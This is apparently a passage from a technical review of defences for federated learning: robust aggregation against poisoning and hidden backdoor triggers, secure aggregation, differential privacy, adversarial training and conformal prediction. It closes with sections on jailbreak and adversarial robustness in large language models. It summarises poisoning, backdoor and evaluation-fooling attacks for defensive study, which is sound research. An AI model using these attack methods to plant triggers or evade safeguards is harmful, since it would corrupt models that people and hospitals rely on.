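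A different design can apparently avoid such a collapse. *Fed-DTCN* describes an anomaly detector with two parts, a shared one that learns the normal behaviour common to all clients and a private one at each client that learns what is peculiar to that client. When the mix of classes differed greatly between clients, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed near 96%, while another federated method's score fell noticeably. These results come from other data, so they don't show that the design would have worked on the medical devices. A new site would also have to train its own private part.

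## What can a hostile participant do to federated learning, and what stops it?

A company that trains a model on pooled data can first check the data for wrong labels and odd records. In federated learning, the server receives only weights from each client, so its operator can't check the data and has to trust that the client trained honestly. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) say this limited view of clients' data and training makes poisoning attacks possible. A hostile client can falsify its own data and train on them as usual (data poisoning), or send weights that didn't come from training (model poisoning). Model poisoning can do more damage, but the attacker needs to control the device's software, not just its data.

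Some attackers want to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. The damage may go unnoticed if it is small. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that a provider whose model could have reached 85% accuracy may accept 80% as the best achievable, because it has nothing to compare it with. Other attackers want to plant a hidden trigger, as in backdoor poisoning. The trigger can be a natural feature, such as stripes on a car, and tests on inputs without it are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

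### Replacing the average

Suppose five clients send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100 for one weight. The mean is 20.8, even though four of the five values are close to 1. A single client can move the mean by any amount, so researchers have proposed other ways of combining updates.

| Rule | Result for the five values | Share of hostile clients it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | None |
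| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | Below half |
| Trimmed mean (drops one value at each end) | 1.03 | Up to the share dropped at each end |
| Krum | 1.0 | Below half, in its original proof |
| Norm clipping, with a limit of 2 | 1.2 | No fixed share; the harm grows with it |

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. As long as most clients are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest clients' values. If two of the five clients sent 100, the median would be at most 1.1, but three could set it to anything.

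The trimmed mean drops the q highest and q lowest values and averages the rest. If at most q clients are hostile, any value of theirs that remains lies between two values from honest clients.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects one client's whole update. With n clients, of which q may be hostile, it gives update uᵢ the score

score(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the n − q − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

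and selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, n = 5 and q = 1, so each score covers the two nearest updates. Both updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02, and the update of 100 scores about 19,600. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires n to be greater than 2q + 2. The hostile clients are then too few to serve as all of one another's nearest neighbours, so a hostile update far from the honest ones gets a high score.

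Norm clipping multiplies any update u whose norm exceeds a limit τ by τ/‖u‖, then averages all the updates, without identifying attackers. If a share h of the clients is hostile, they can move the average by at most 2hτ per round, which is little when h is small.

Clipping takes hardly more computation than plain averaging, but Krum compares every pair of updates. With 5,000 phones in a round, that means about 12.5 million comparisons, and each update has as many values as the model has parameters.

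### When an honest client looks hostile

All these rules work best when honest clients send similar updates. The simplest counterexample in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) has an odd number of honest clients, about half sending +1 and the rest −1. The mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1, which suits only about half of the clients.

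They also trained networks on handwritten digits, and the table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and centred clipping limits each update's distance from a running estimate of the average. In the last two columns, five of 25 clients are hostile and all copy one honest client's update, which gives that client too much influence. Those columns use a different division of the digits, so they aren't comparable with the first two.

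| Rule | Similar clients, no attack | Unlike clients, no attack | Unlike clients, copying attack | Same attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When clients' data differed, Krum and the two medians lost 8 to 17 points of accuracy even without an attacker. Some digits were much rarer than others in these data, and Karimireddy and colleagues explain that the models had learned only the two or three most common digits. Such models could reach 80% accuracy only if the test images were unbalanced too. Their worst-group accuracy, with each digit as a group, would be close to zero.

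Bucketing, their remedy, sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages differ less from one another than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to ignore an unusual honest client. But if two of ten clients are hostile and end up in different pairs, they corrupt two of the five averages, which raises the hostile share from 20% to 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) criticises bucketing for this increase and for relying on random groupings that may not make the averages any more alike. Its method, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours, estimated the honest average more accurately in its tests.

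No aggregation rule can always distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. Suppose ten clients each have a loss of ½(w − a)², where a = 0 for nine of them and a = 1 for the tenth. If the tenth client is honest, the best shared value is 0.1. If it is an attacker imitating such a client, the best value for the nine honest clients is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it has to produce the same value. The safest choice is 0.05, which is wrong by 0.05 either way, and further training doesn't reduce this error.

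Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version. For any training method, there are clients for which

expected ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ constant × h ζ²

at the final weights w. Here F is the average loss of the honest clients, h is the hostile share and ζ² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from their average. In the example, h = 0.1 and ζ² = 0.09 if the tenth client is honest, so hζ² is 0.009, and the squared gradient at w = 0.05 is 0.0025.

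For minority clients, the choice of rule can matter more than this limit. Suppose four of the ten clients have a = 1. The mean is 0.4 but the median is 0, so those four clients have no effect on the median. Their loss is 0.5 with the median and 0.18 with the mean. If they are hospitals with a different patient population, using the median to defend against attackers gives them a worse model than the mean would.

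This problem can be avoided if one model can fit every honest client's data. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero as training approaches that model, so an attacker's update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large networks usually meet this condition. They can't meet it when clients need different answers to the same input, as with the regions that say "soda" and "pop".

### How large is the threat in practice?

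Most early papers on poisoning assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this absurd for a service like Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, because 25% would be 250 million phones. They argue that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For the keyboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their price of $25 each, not counting the labor to break into them and keep the attack running.

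They tested attacks meant to wreck the model, including new and stronger ones of their own, on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 photographs and shopping records. With norm clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum (which averages several updates chosen by Krum), accuracy fell by at most one percentage point when the share of hostile clients was realistic. In most settings, this held even when 1% of clients were hostile. Clipping did as well as the more complicated rules, except in a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile clients, where it lost up to 5 points and the other two lost none.

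Shejwalkar and colleagues also claim that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence is much weaker. According to their introduction, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy by 4 points on the photographs, 9 on the shopping records and 10 on the characters, although a later section gives only 2 for the characters. The photograph test had 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of that is a tenth of a client, so it isn't clear what the test simulated. They also recorded the best accuracy in any round, so a model that an attack destroyed late in training would still score well. That is fair only if the provider keeps earlier versions and can tell which was best.

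Plain averaging withstood the attacks mainly because the server rarely chose a hostile client. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients hostile, about one round in 200 includes a hostile client. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that real services may use up to 5,000 clients per round. At the same hostile share, 39% of those rounds would include at least one. Their argument therefore depends on clipping, because a single hostile client can ruin a model trained with plain averaging.

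The argument also assumes that the provider keeps out fake accounts. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, reply that an attacker needn't break into real phones, because software on a laptop can imitate many of them. They found that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out by pushing the model in different directions in different rounds. Their attack pushes in the same direction every round, and they report that it defeated eight defences, often reducing the model to random guessing. But their motivating example has one fake client for every five genuine ones, and an attacker would need 200 million fakes to match that on the keyboard. On a new service with 10,000 users, 2,000 would be enough. Shejwalkar and colleagues would answer that a provider with so many fake accounts should fix its registration system before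 using federated learning.

Hospitals differ because one hostile member in a federation of 20 is 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning harmless in federations of 50 organisations, even with plain averaging. They didn't test model poisoning there because they consider it unlikely among organisations with contracts and professionally maintained software. Their reasoning is plausible for deliberate attacks, but a software fault could make a hospital send the same damaging updates, so clipping is still sensible.

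Later researchers have largely accepted the criticism that attack studies assume unrealistic shares of hostile participants. *BadSampler* (2024) tests a new attack within Shejwalkar and colleagues' ranges. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, agree that most poisoning attacks fail at scale, and instead study adversarial examples that transfer between clients.

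### Hidden triggers under realistic conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues' results don't cover attacks that plant hidden triggers, which need to change the model's answers on only a few inputs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six such attacks on images, text and tables. They used 100 clients with different data, devices and connections, and the server chose ten at random each round. This random choice alone weakens an attacker considerably, who would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to have at least four among the ten in 99% of rounds.

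Under the idealised conditions of earlier papers, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under more realistic conditions, the results depended on the attack and the data. On a table of hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others did much worse. On shopping records, one attack succeeded at a particular share of hostile participants, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs also collapsed at that share, so a provider would probably have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

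Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the risk but that hidden triggers remain a real threat. They call it "realistic" for 1% to 10% of participants to be hostile, at least ten times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning and a hundred times the share they allow for model poisoning. Chen and colleagues also used no defence, because only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms they list offer a rule designed to resist poisoning.

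Norm clipping helps less against triggers than against attempts to wreck the model. In tests from *RoFL* (2021), clipping removed much of the advantage of model poisoning, but data poisoning was still at least 60% as successful at planting a trigger. An attacker who trains normally on falsified data can send an update of ordinary size, which clipping leaves unchanged.

### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

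Updates can reveal a client's private data even when the data stay on the device. Suppose a model computes w·x + b and a client takes one training step on a single patient, aged 60 with a temperature of 39 °C. The gradient for each weight is the patient's value multiplied by an error term, and the gradient for b is the error term alone. If the error term is −0.5, the server receives −30, −19.5 and −0.5, and dividing the first two by the third gives 60 and 39. Larger networks and batches mix many values, which makes reconstruction harder, but Xiong and colleagues cite work that recovers private data or labels from gradients.

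Secure aggregation, which Bonawitz and colleagues developed for phones in 2017, lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, clients A, B and C might have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. A adds 5 and B subtracts it, B adds 7 and C subtracts it, and C adds 3 and A subtracts it. The server receives 3.0, 3.1 and −3.1, which add up to the correct total of 3.0. In practice the random numbers come from a range so large that a masked update reveals nothing by itself.

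Secure aggregation conflicts with the defences against poisoning. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual updates. If five clients' updates add up to 104, a server that sees only the total can't tell which client sent 100. The server also can't clip updates it can't see, and a hostile client won't clip its own. *RoFL* has each client prove cryptographically that its update is within the size limit, without revealing the update. It argues that even revealing the size would reduce privacy only marginally. Many providers avoid the conflict by not using secure aggregation, and five of the nine industrial platforms in Chen and colleagues' list don't offer it.

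### What differential privacy gives and costs

Secure aggregation doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does, by making the training result almost independent of any one client. If D and D′ are the same set of clients except that one is missing from D′, then for every set S of possible models

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S]

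and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. (This ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the perturbation budget. The usual methods also add a tiny constant to the right side.) With ε = 1, one client's participation can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. To achieve this, the server typically clips every update and adds random noise to the sum.

The guarantee also limits poisoning, because it covers hostile clients. A single attacker can make training at most 2.7 times as likely to produce a model with a hidden trigger, but for ten attackers the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times, which is no protection.

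The noise lowers accuracy, especially in small federations. Suppose clipping limits each client's value for a weight to 1, and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the sum. The noise in the average then has a standard deviation of 0.001 with 10,000 phones but 0.5 with 20 hospitals, which is half the largest value any hospital could send. Stronger protection requires more noise. CRFL, a defence that uses clipping and noise to certify predictions against hidden triggers, had 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, while plain averaging had 86.6%.

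Differential privacy puts unusual clients at a disadvantage even when nobody attacks. If the model must come out almost the same with or without any one hospital's data, it can't learn much from a hospital whose patients are unlike everyone else's.

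## Do the three defences help or hinder one another?

A group of hospitals might want a model that learns from all their scans, resists altered images and warns doctors when it may be wrong. Developers can combine any two of the three defences, but in most experiments one makes the other less effective or increases the computing resources it needs.

### Adversarial training and confidence

Large networks tend to be overconfident after ordinary training, but adversarial training with a pixel (ℓ∞) budget usually makes them underconfident. Croce and colleagues measured the calibration of CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on unaltered test images. The expected calibration error averaged 21 percentage points for the robust models and reached 70 for one of them, compared with 4 for the ordinary network. Only one of the robust models was overconfident.

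The training loss probably explains much of this. It fits the network's probabilities to the altered images, on which the network is right less often, so the probabilities are too low for clean images. Suppose a network has 64% confidence in each of its answers and 85% of them are right. A hospital that refers every case below 80% confidence to a doctor will refer all of these, although the network is accurate enough to answer them. With two possible answers, dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.33 raises the confidence from 64% to 85%.

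Croce and colleagues found that temperature scaling removed much but not all of the difference between robust and ordinary models. The scaling also raises confidence on attacked images, where the network may be right only half the time, so a temperature chosen on clean images could make low confidence a weaker warning during an attack.

Low confidence was also a less reliable sign of an unfamiliar image in the ℓ∞ models than in ordinary ones, in tests on CIFAR-100 objects, house numbers and textures. This is probably because a network that already has low confidence on familiar images can't lower it much further on unfamiliar ones. Extra training data can improve detection in ordinary networks, but it didn't help the robust ones in the same way.

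Models trained with an ℓ₂ budget had none of these problems. Some were better calibrated than the ordinary network before temperature scaling, and they detected novel images about as well. One detected them better, because its developers had also trained it to detect novel images under attack. Robustness therefore doesn't have to harm uncertainty estimates, but a developer who uses the common ℓ∞ method should recalibrate the model afterwards. However, Croce and colleagues measured calibration only on familiar data, and underconfidence might be an advantage after a shift that lowers accuracy.

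### Prediction sets under attack

Standard conformal prediction loses its guarantee when someone alters the inputs. With the earlier threshold of 0.8, the prediction set includes only labels that score 0.8 or less, where a label's score is 1 minus its probability. If an attacker lowers the right label's probability from 30% to 10%, its score rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and the label drops out of the set. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with demonstrating this failure in 2022 and proposing a repair.

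The repair raises the threshold, as *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains. If no permitted change can raise a score by more than M, then

score(altered input, y) ≤ score(clean input, y) + M

for every label y. Any label that would have been in the set for the clean input will be in the set for the altered one if the threshold is τ + M instead of τ. Coverage therefore stays at 90% or higher.

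Gendler and colleagues get the margin M from randomised smoothing. They average each score over noisy copies of the input and convert the average with Φ⁻¹, the bell-curve function from Cohen and colleagues' certificate. An ℓ₂ change of size ε can then raise the result by at most ε/σ, where σ is the noise level. With ε = σ = 0.5, the margin is 1. A threshold of 0.8 converts to 0.84, rises to 1.84 and converts back to 0.967. The set now includes every label with a probability of at least 3.3%, instead of 20%. In the earlier example, the set {cat, dog} would gain "fox", at 9%.

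Larger budgets quickly make the sets useless. The usual pixel budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ₂ change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values. With σ = 0.5, the same threshold would then admit every label with a probability above 0.0008%.

The original method's proof also had a gap, because it treated the averages as exact when a computer can only estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies. Yan and colleagues added an allowance for this error. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that the corrected method often puts every label in the set. Yan and colleagues then made the sets much smaller, either by transforming the scores after training or by taking set size into account during training.

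Another approach uses the held-out data to correct for attacks. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) credits Zargarbashi and colleagues with a theorem that allows either of two corrections. The developer can include a label in the prediction set if any clean input within the attack budget could have led to its inclusion. Or the developer can compute the worst score an attacker could cause on each held-out example and set the threshold from those scores, which has to be done only once.

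In CIFAR-10 tests from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), robust conformal sets kept their coverage under PGD attacks, while ordinary sets lost it. But an attacker can target the size of the sets instead. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the set as large as possible. A set of ten labels may still contain the right answer, but a doctor learns nothing from it. Raising the threshold can't prevent this, because that also enlarges the sets.

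### Adversarial training across clients

In federated adversarial training, each client has to make its own adversarial examples because the server has no images to alter. Every client starts a round with the same weights, but after a few local steps it is making examples against its own version of the model. A client with mostly cats and dogs will train mainly against changes that make the model mistake cats for dogs, while a client with mostly ships and trucks will train against quite different changes. The adversarial examples therefore add to the client drift that differences in the clients' data already cause.

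In *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with five clients, each making one pass through its data per round. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, first network | CIFAR-10, second network | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 75 / 42 | 75 / 44 | 84.5 / 72 |
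| Federated, similar clients | 74.5 / 42 | 75 / 44 | 84 / 72 |
| Federated, unlike clients | 67 / 36 | 68.5 / 36 | 84 / 58 |

Federated training barely reduced accuracy when clients had similar data, but it reduced robust accuracy by 6 to 14 points when their data differed. Shah and colleagues say that adversarial training also worsens the loss of clean accuracy when clients' data differ, but their figures don't consistently show this. Moving from pooled data to clients with different data reduced clean accuracy by 9.5, 5 and 4.5 points under ordinary training, and by 8, 6.5 and 0.5 points under adversarial training.

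Adversarial training also needed about 800 rounds to converge when clients' data differed, compared with 300 for ordinary training. The usual way to reduce the number of rounds is to do more local training in each one, but here that reduces robustness. With ten clients and the first CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy after 50 rounds was 25.4% with 20 local passes per round and 21.7% with 50. A penalty for drifting from the other clients' weights raised these figures to 30.1% and 30.7%. Shah and colleagues' own method adds a schedule that starts with many local passes and gradually reduces them.

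*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that stronger attacks during training increased client drift, and that robust accuracy fell late in training. Its remedy gives more weight to clients with a low adversarial loss and less to those with a high one, so a hospital with unusually difficult cases would have less influence on the model. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it is the opposite of agnostic federated learning, which protects the client with the highest loss.

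*FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), the first study of federated adversarial training, included a more realistic test with handwritten characters from 3,500 users, three of whom trained in each round. Training failed to converge when clients altered half or all of their examples. It converged when they altered 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. The resulting model had 72.3% clean and 33.7% robust accuracy, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% for pooled adversarial training. Pooled training had the same trouble converging, so federation wasn't the only cause. The robust accuracy figures are too high, since a stronger attack lowered them by 10% to 20%.

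### Hostile clients and false robustness

Zizzo and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training still works when the server uses rules that resist poisoning. Without an attacker, the trimmed mean did no harm on handwritten digits, while Krum lowered robust accuracy from 90.9% to 81.8%. When 24 of the 51 clients were hostile, robust accuracy with the trimmed mean peaked at 46.2% and soon fell, but clean accuracy reached 94.0%, so a check of clean accuracy alone would have missed most of the damage.

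The attack on Krum was worse because it also made the model look robust on the standard test. The hostile clients trained one layer of the network so that its gradients no longer helped an attacker find adversarial examples, and left the other layers alone so that Krum would still select their update. The model's accuracy against PGD appeared to be 82.0%, but it fell to 0.3% when Zizzo and colleagues rescaled the logits before computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found the same false robustness in published defences, but here the clients caused it on purpose. Nearly half the clients were hostile, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, so the test shows only that such an attack is possible.

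### Clients that can't afford it

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, say that adversarial training takes 3 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. Memory is a problem too, because robust models need to be large. In tests by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedProphet*, a small network reached 66.6% clean and 54.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A larger network that needed five times the memory reached 79.7% and 56.8%. When each device trained only part of the larger network, accuracy was 67.1% and 54.1%, about the same as with the small network.

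FedProphet divides the large network into modules and trains them one after another, each against attacks on its own inputs. Tang and colleagues report almost the same accuracy as training the whole network, with 80% less memory. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, reduces computation by training on one-step attacks, but this may not protect against PGD if the perturbation budget is large.

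Hong and colleagues let the strong clients do the adversarial training and pass some of the benefit to the weak ones. Their networks keep separate normalisation statistics for clean and altered images, as in AdvProp. A weak client never makes altered images, so the server estimates its missing statistics from those of the strong clients, giving most weight to clients whose clean statistics are similar to the weak client's. Small differences in similarity change the weights a lot, so two strong clients with similarities of 0.95 and 0.93 get weights of 88% and 12%. The weak client then trains on clean images with both sets of statistics, which takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

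Sharing robustness between clients was tested on five sets of digit images divided among 50 clients. Robust accuracy was 62.0% when every client trained adversarially and 55.8% when only 20% did. Under AutoAttack, it was 48.3%, compared with 32.9% for federated averaging with the same kind of adversarial training. The gain was smaller on larger images from six domains, such as paintings and sketches, where robust accuracy was 35.7% when all clients trained adversarially and 28.1% when 20% did. Sharing robustness is therefore a reasonable choice for phones, provided some of the clients that can train adversarially have data like those of the clients that can't.

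### Attacks that transfer between clients

Federated averaging gives every client the finished model, so a hostile client can attack it with full knowledge of its weights. If clients keep their own versions, the attacker has to make adversarial examples against one version and hope that they also fool another.

Xiong and colleagues argue that such examples transfer better when the two clients' data are similar, because similar data lead to similar weights. They tested this with 10 or 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The more the attacker's and victim's class shares differed, the more the loss from the same altered image differed between their models. The rank correlation was above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. (The theorem is weaker support. As printed, it adds up the differences between the two clients' class shares, which always gives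 zero.)

Differences between clients' data still offered no practical protection. Ordinarily trained models had less than 1% accuracy under every transferred attack, whether or not their clients had similar data. Adversarial training helped a great deal, but less when clients' data differed. With adversarial training, one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one of these attacks was 81.6% when clients had similar data and 47.5% when they did not. Xiong and colleagues added a filter that weakens the parts of an image most sensitive to attack, which raised these figures to 83.3% and 52.6%. Their defence tests cover only transferred attacks, so accuracy could be much lower against an attacker who has the attacked model's weights.

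### Prediction sets across clients

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage even when federated training has left a model badly calibrated, as happened with the medical devices in Robalino-Díaz and colleagues' study. Lu and colleagues proposed a federated version in 2023. Each client computes scores on its own held-out examples and sends them, or a summary, to the server. With K clients and N scores in total, the threshold for 90% coverage is the score in position 0.9 × (N + K), rounded up.

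The guarantee applies to a mixture of the clients' data in which each client's share is proportional to its number of held-out examples plus one. Suppose hospital A has 899 held-out patients and hospital B has 99. The threshold is the 900th smallest of the 998 scores, and coverage is at least 90% when 90% of patients come from A and 10% from B. Coverage could be 94.4% at A and 50% at B, and in the extreme case all the misses could be at B.

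A new hospital can rely on the 90% coverage only if its patients resemble this mixture. If half resembled A's patients and half resembled B's, coverage in the example would be 72%. The server could instead use the highest of the clients' separate thresholds, which keeps coverage at 90% or above for every mixture of A and B but makes the prediction sets larger. Neither choice guarantees coverage for patients unlike those at any client.

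Plassier and colleagues addressed label shift in the same year, using differential privacy to protect the clients' data. They weight each score by how much more common its label is at a given hospital than across the federation. If 10% of patients in the federation have a disease and 40% of this hospital's do, scores from ill patients get a weight of 4 and the others get 0.67. Like any label-shift correction, this works only if the disease looks the same at every hospital.

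The safest option for a new hospital is to label some of its own patients. Nine are enough for a 90% guarantee if the hospital uses the highest of their nine scores as the threshold. But the actual coverage depends on which nine patients it labels, and will be below 77% about one time in ten.

Sharing scores gives a hostile client another way to attack. If hospital B reported 99 enormous scores, the 900th smallest would be one of them, and every patient's set would contain every diagnosis.

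### Using all three

None of these studies tests all three defences together. *SAFE* combines federated and adversarial training, and the work on robust prediction sets assumes that one organisation holds all the data. The results for pairs of defences suggest that adversarial training across clients with different data may make the model's confidence wrong by a different amount for each client. A single temperature or threshold for the whole federation would then suit some clients badly.

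A fair test would train models with every combination of the three defences, using the same data and the same amount of computation for each, then measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy and calibration at a hospital that took no part in training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with ten attack steps uses enough computation to train an ensemble of nine ordinary networks.

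## Do the three defences work for large language models?

A large language model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Robustness is harder to define for these models than for image models because text has no agreed equivalent of the pixel budget. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can change text only by whole tokens, and the number of tokens changed is a poor guide to the effect. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer, while a complete rewording may leave it the same.

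The training distribution P is also vast and often secret. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models, trained it on 18 trillion tokens that they did not release. Without the training text, outsiders can only guess which questions are out-of-distribution.

### Adversarial training without hostile text

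Adversarial training needs new attacks on the current model throughout training. For images, the gradient shows how to change every pixel at once, but for text it gives a small change to the numbers that represent a token, and usually no token matches the result. An attack on text therefore has to search through replacement tokens, running the model on many of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to fill ten positions. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) says this kind of training is often impractical for large language models because the search takes so much computation.

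A network first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The faster method can alter these embeddings directly by gradient steps within a budget, as PGD changes pixels. The altered embeddings usually match no real text. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" has (0.7, 0.6), a distance of 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, training covers points near "good" that no typed word produces, but it never reaches "fine".

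Continuous adversarial training helps against real hostile text, though it isn't obvious why it should. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation and tests the method against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. It treats robustness and usefulness as a trade-off, and reports that an extra penalty on the embeddings improves either one without reducing the other. Some of the lost usefulness may come from models refusing harmless requests that resemble hostile ones. Another variant, MixAT, adds some real hostile text to the training and takes about as long.

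### Model size and computation

Howe and colleagues measured how adversarial training depends on scale. They mostly used language models as classifiers, for tasks such as detecting spam, because a wrong label is easier to recognise than a harmful answer. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the adversarial training tests had about 12 billion. The attacks added a short string to each input. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassified after this change. A model with 99% clean accuracy and a 5% attack success rate therefore has a robust accuracy of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94%.

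Larger models were not reliably more robust before adversarial training. On film reviews, the attack success rate was almost 100% for a model with 8 million parameters and below 20% for one with 12 billion. On spam, however, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that size alone doesn't consistently improve robustness.

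In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. Five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or rose, whereas it falls in most adversarially trained image classifiers. This may not carry over to models that write free text, because these tasks had only two possible answers.

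During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. For a model of any given size, when the defender doubled the computation spent on training, the attacker could keep fooling the model 2% of the time by less than doubling their own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack. That depends on the trend continuing beyond the sizes they tested.

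The protection also depended on where the hostile string appeared. After training with strings at the end of the input, large models kept most of their robustness when the string came 90% of the way through the input. No model reliably withstood a string at the beginning. Many published defences have failed against attacks adapted to them, and Howe and colleagues say that over a decade of research has not found a reliable defence.

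### More computation at answer time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In many of their tests, the attack success rate approached zero as the models reasoned more, although the researchers had done no adversarial training for these tasks. There were important exceptions. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that on images altered to fool other models, more reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%.

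Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but only if the attacker can't see the intermediate steps. When the steps were visible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, likely because a longer text has more places where something harmful can appear. If each of 1,000 steps had a 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

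In October 2025, McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra computation helps more when training has already made the model robust. An instruction to ignore manipulation is useless if the manipulated input prevents the model from following instructions. They compared three related models that answer questions about images, and asked each model to identify the object in each of 200 images from a list of 30 labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

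| Earlier adversarial training | Clean images, direct answer | Clean images, with reasoning | Attacked images, direct answer | Attacked images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| Light | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Extensive | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

On attacked images, reasoning added 6.5 points for the model without adversarial training and 9.5 and 11 points for the two adversarially trained models. McDonald and colleagues stress that only the two larger gains were statistically significant. However, the gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points differ by six images, so this test alone is weak support for their hypothesis. When all three models used reasoning, the adversarially trained ones were also about ten points less accurate on clean images.

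The tests with a stronger attacker, who knew the model's weights, are more convincing. They added computation crudely, by repeating in the prompt a text that contradicted the attacker's goal. Five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps needed for a successful attack from 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for the model without adversarial training. With a quarter of the perturbation budget, the lightly adversarially trained model also benefited, and its average rose from 19 steps to 27. Repetition therefore makes attacks require more computation but doesn't rule them out, because an attacker can still take more steps. All these attacks altered images, so the results may not apply to hostile text.

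### Grouping answers by meaning

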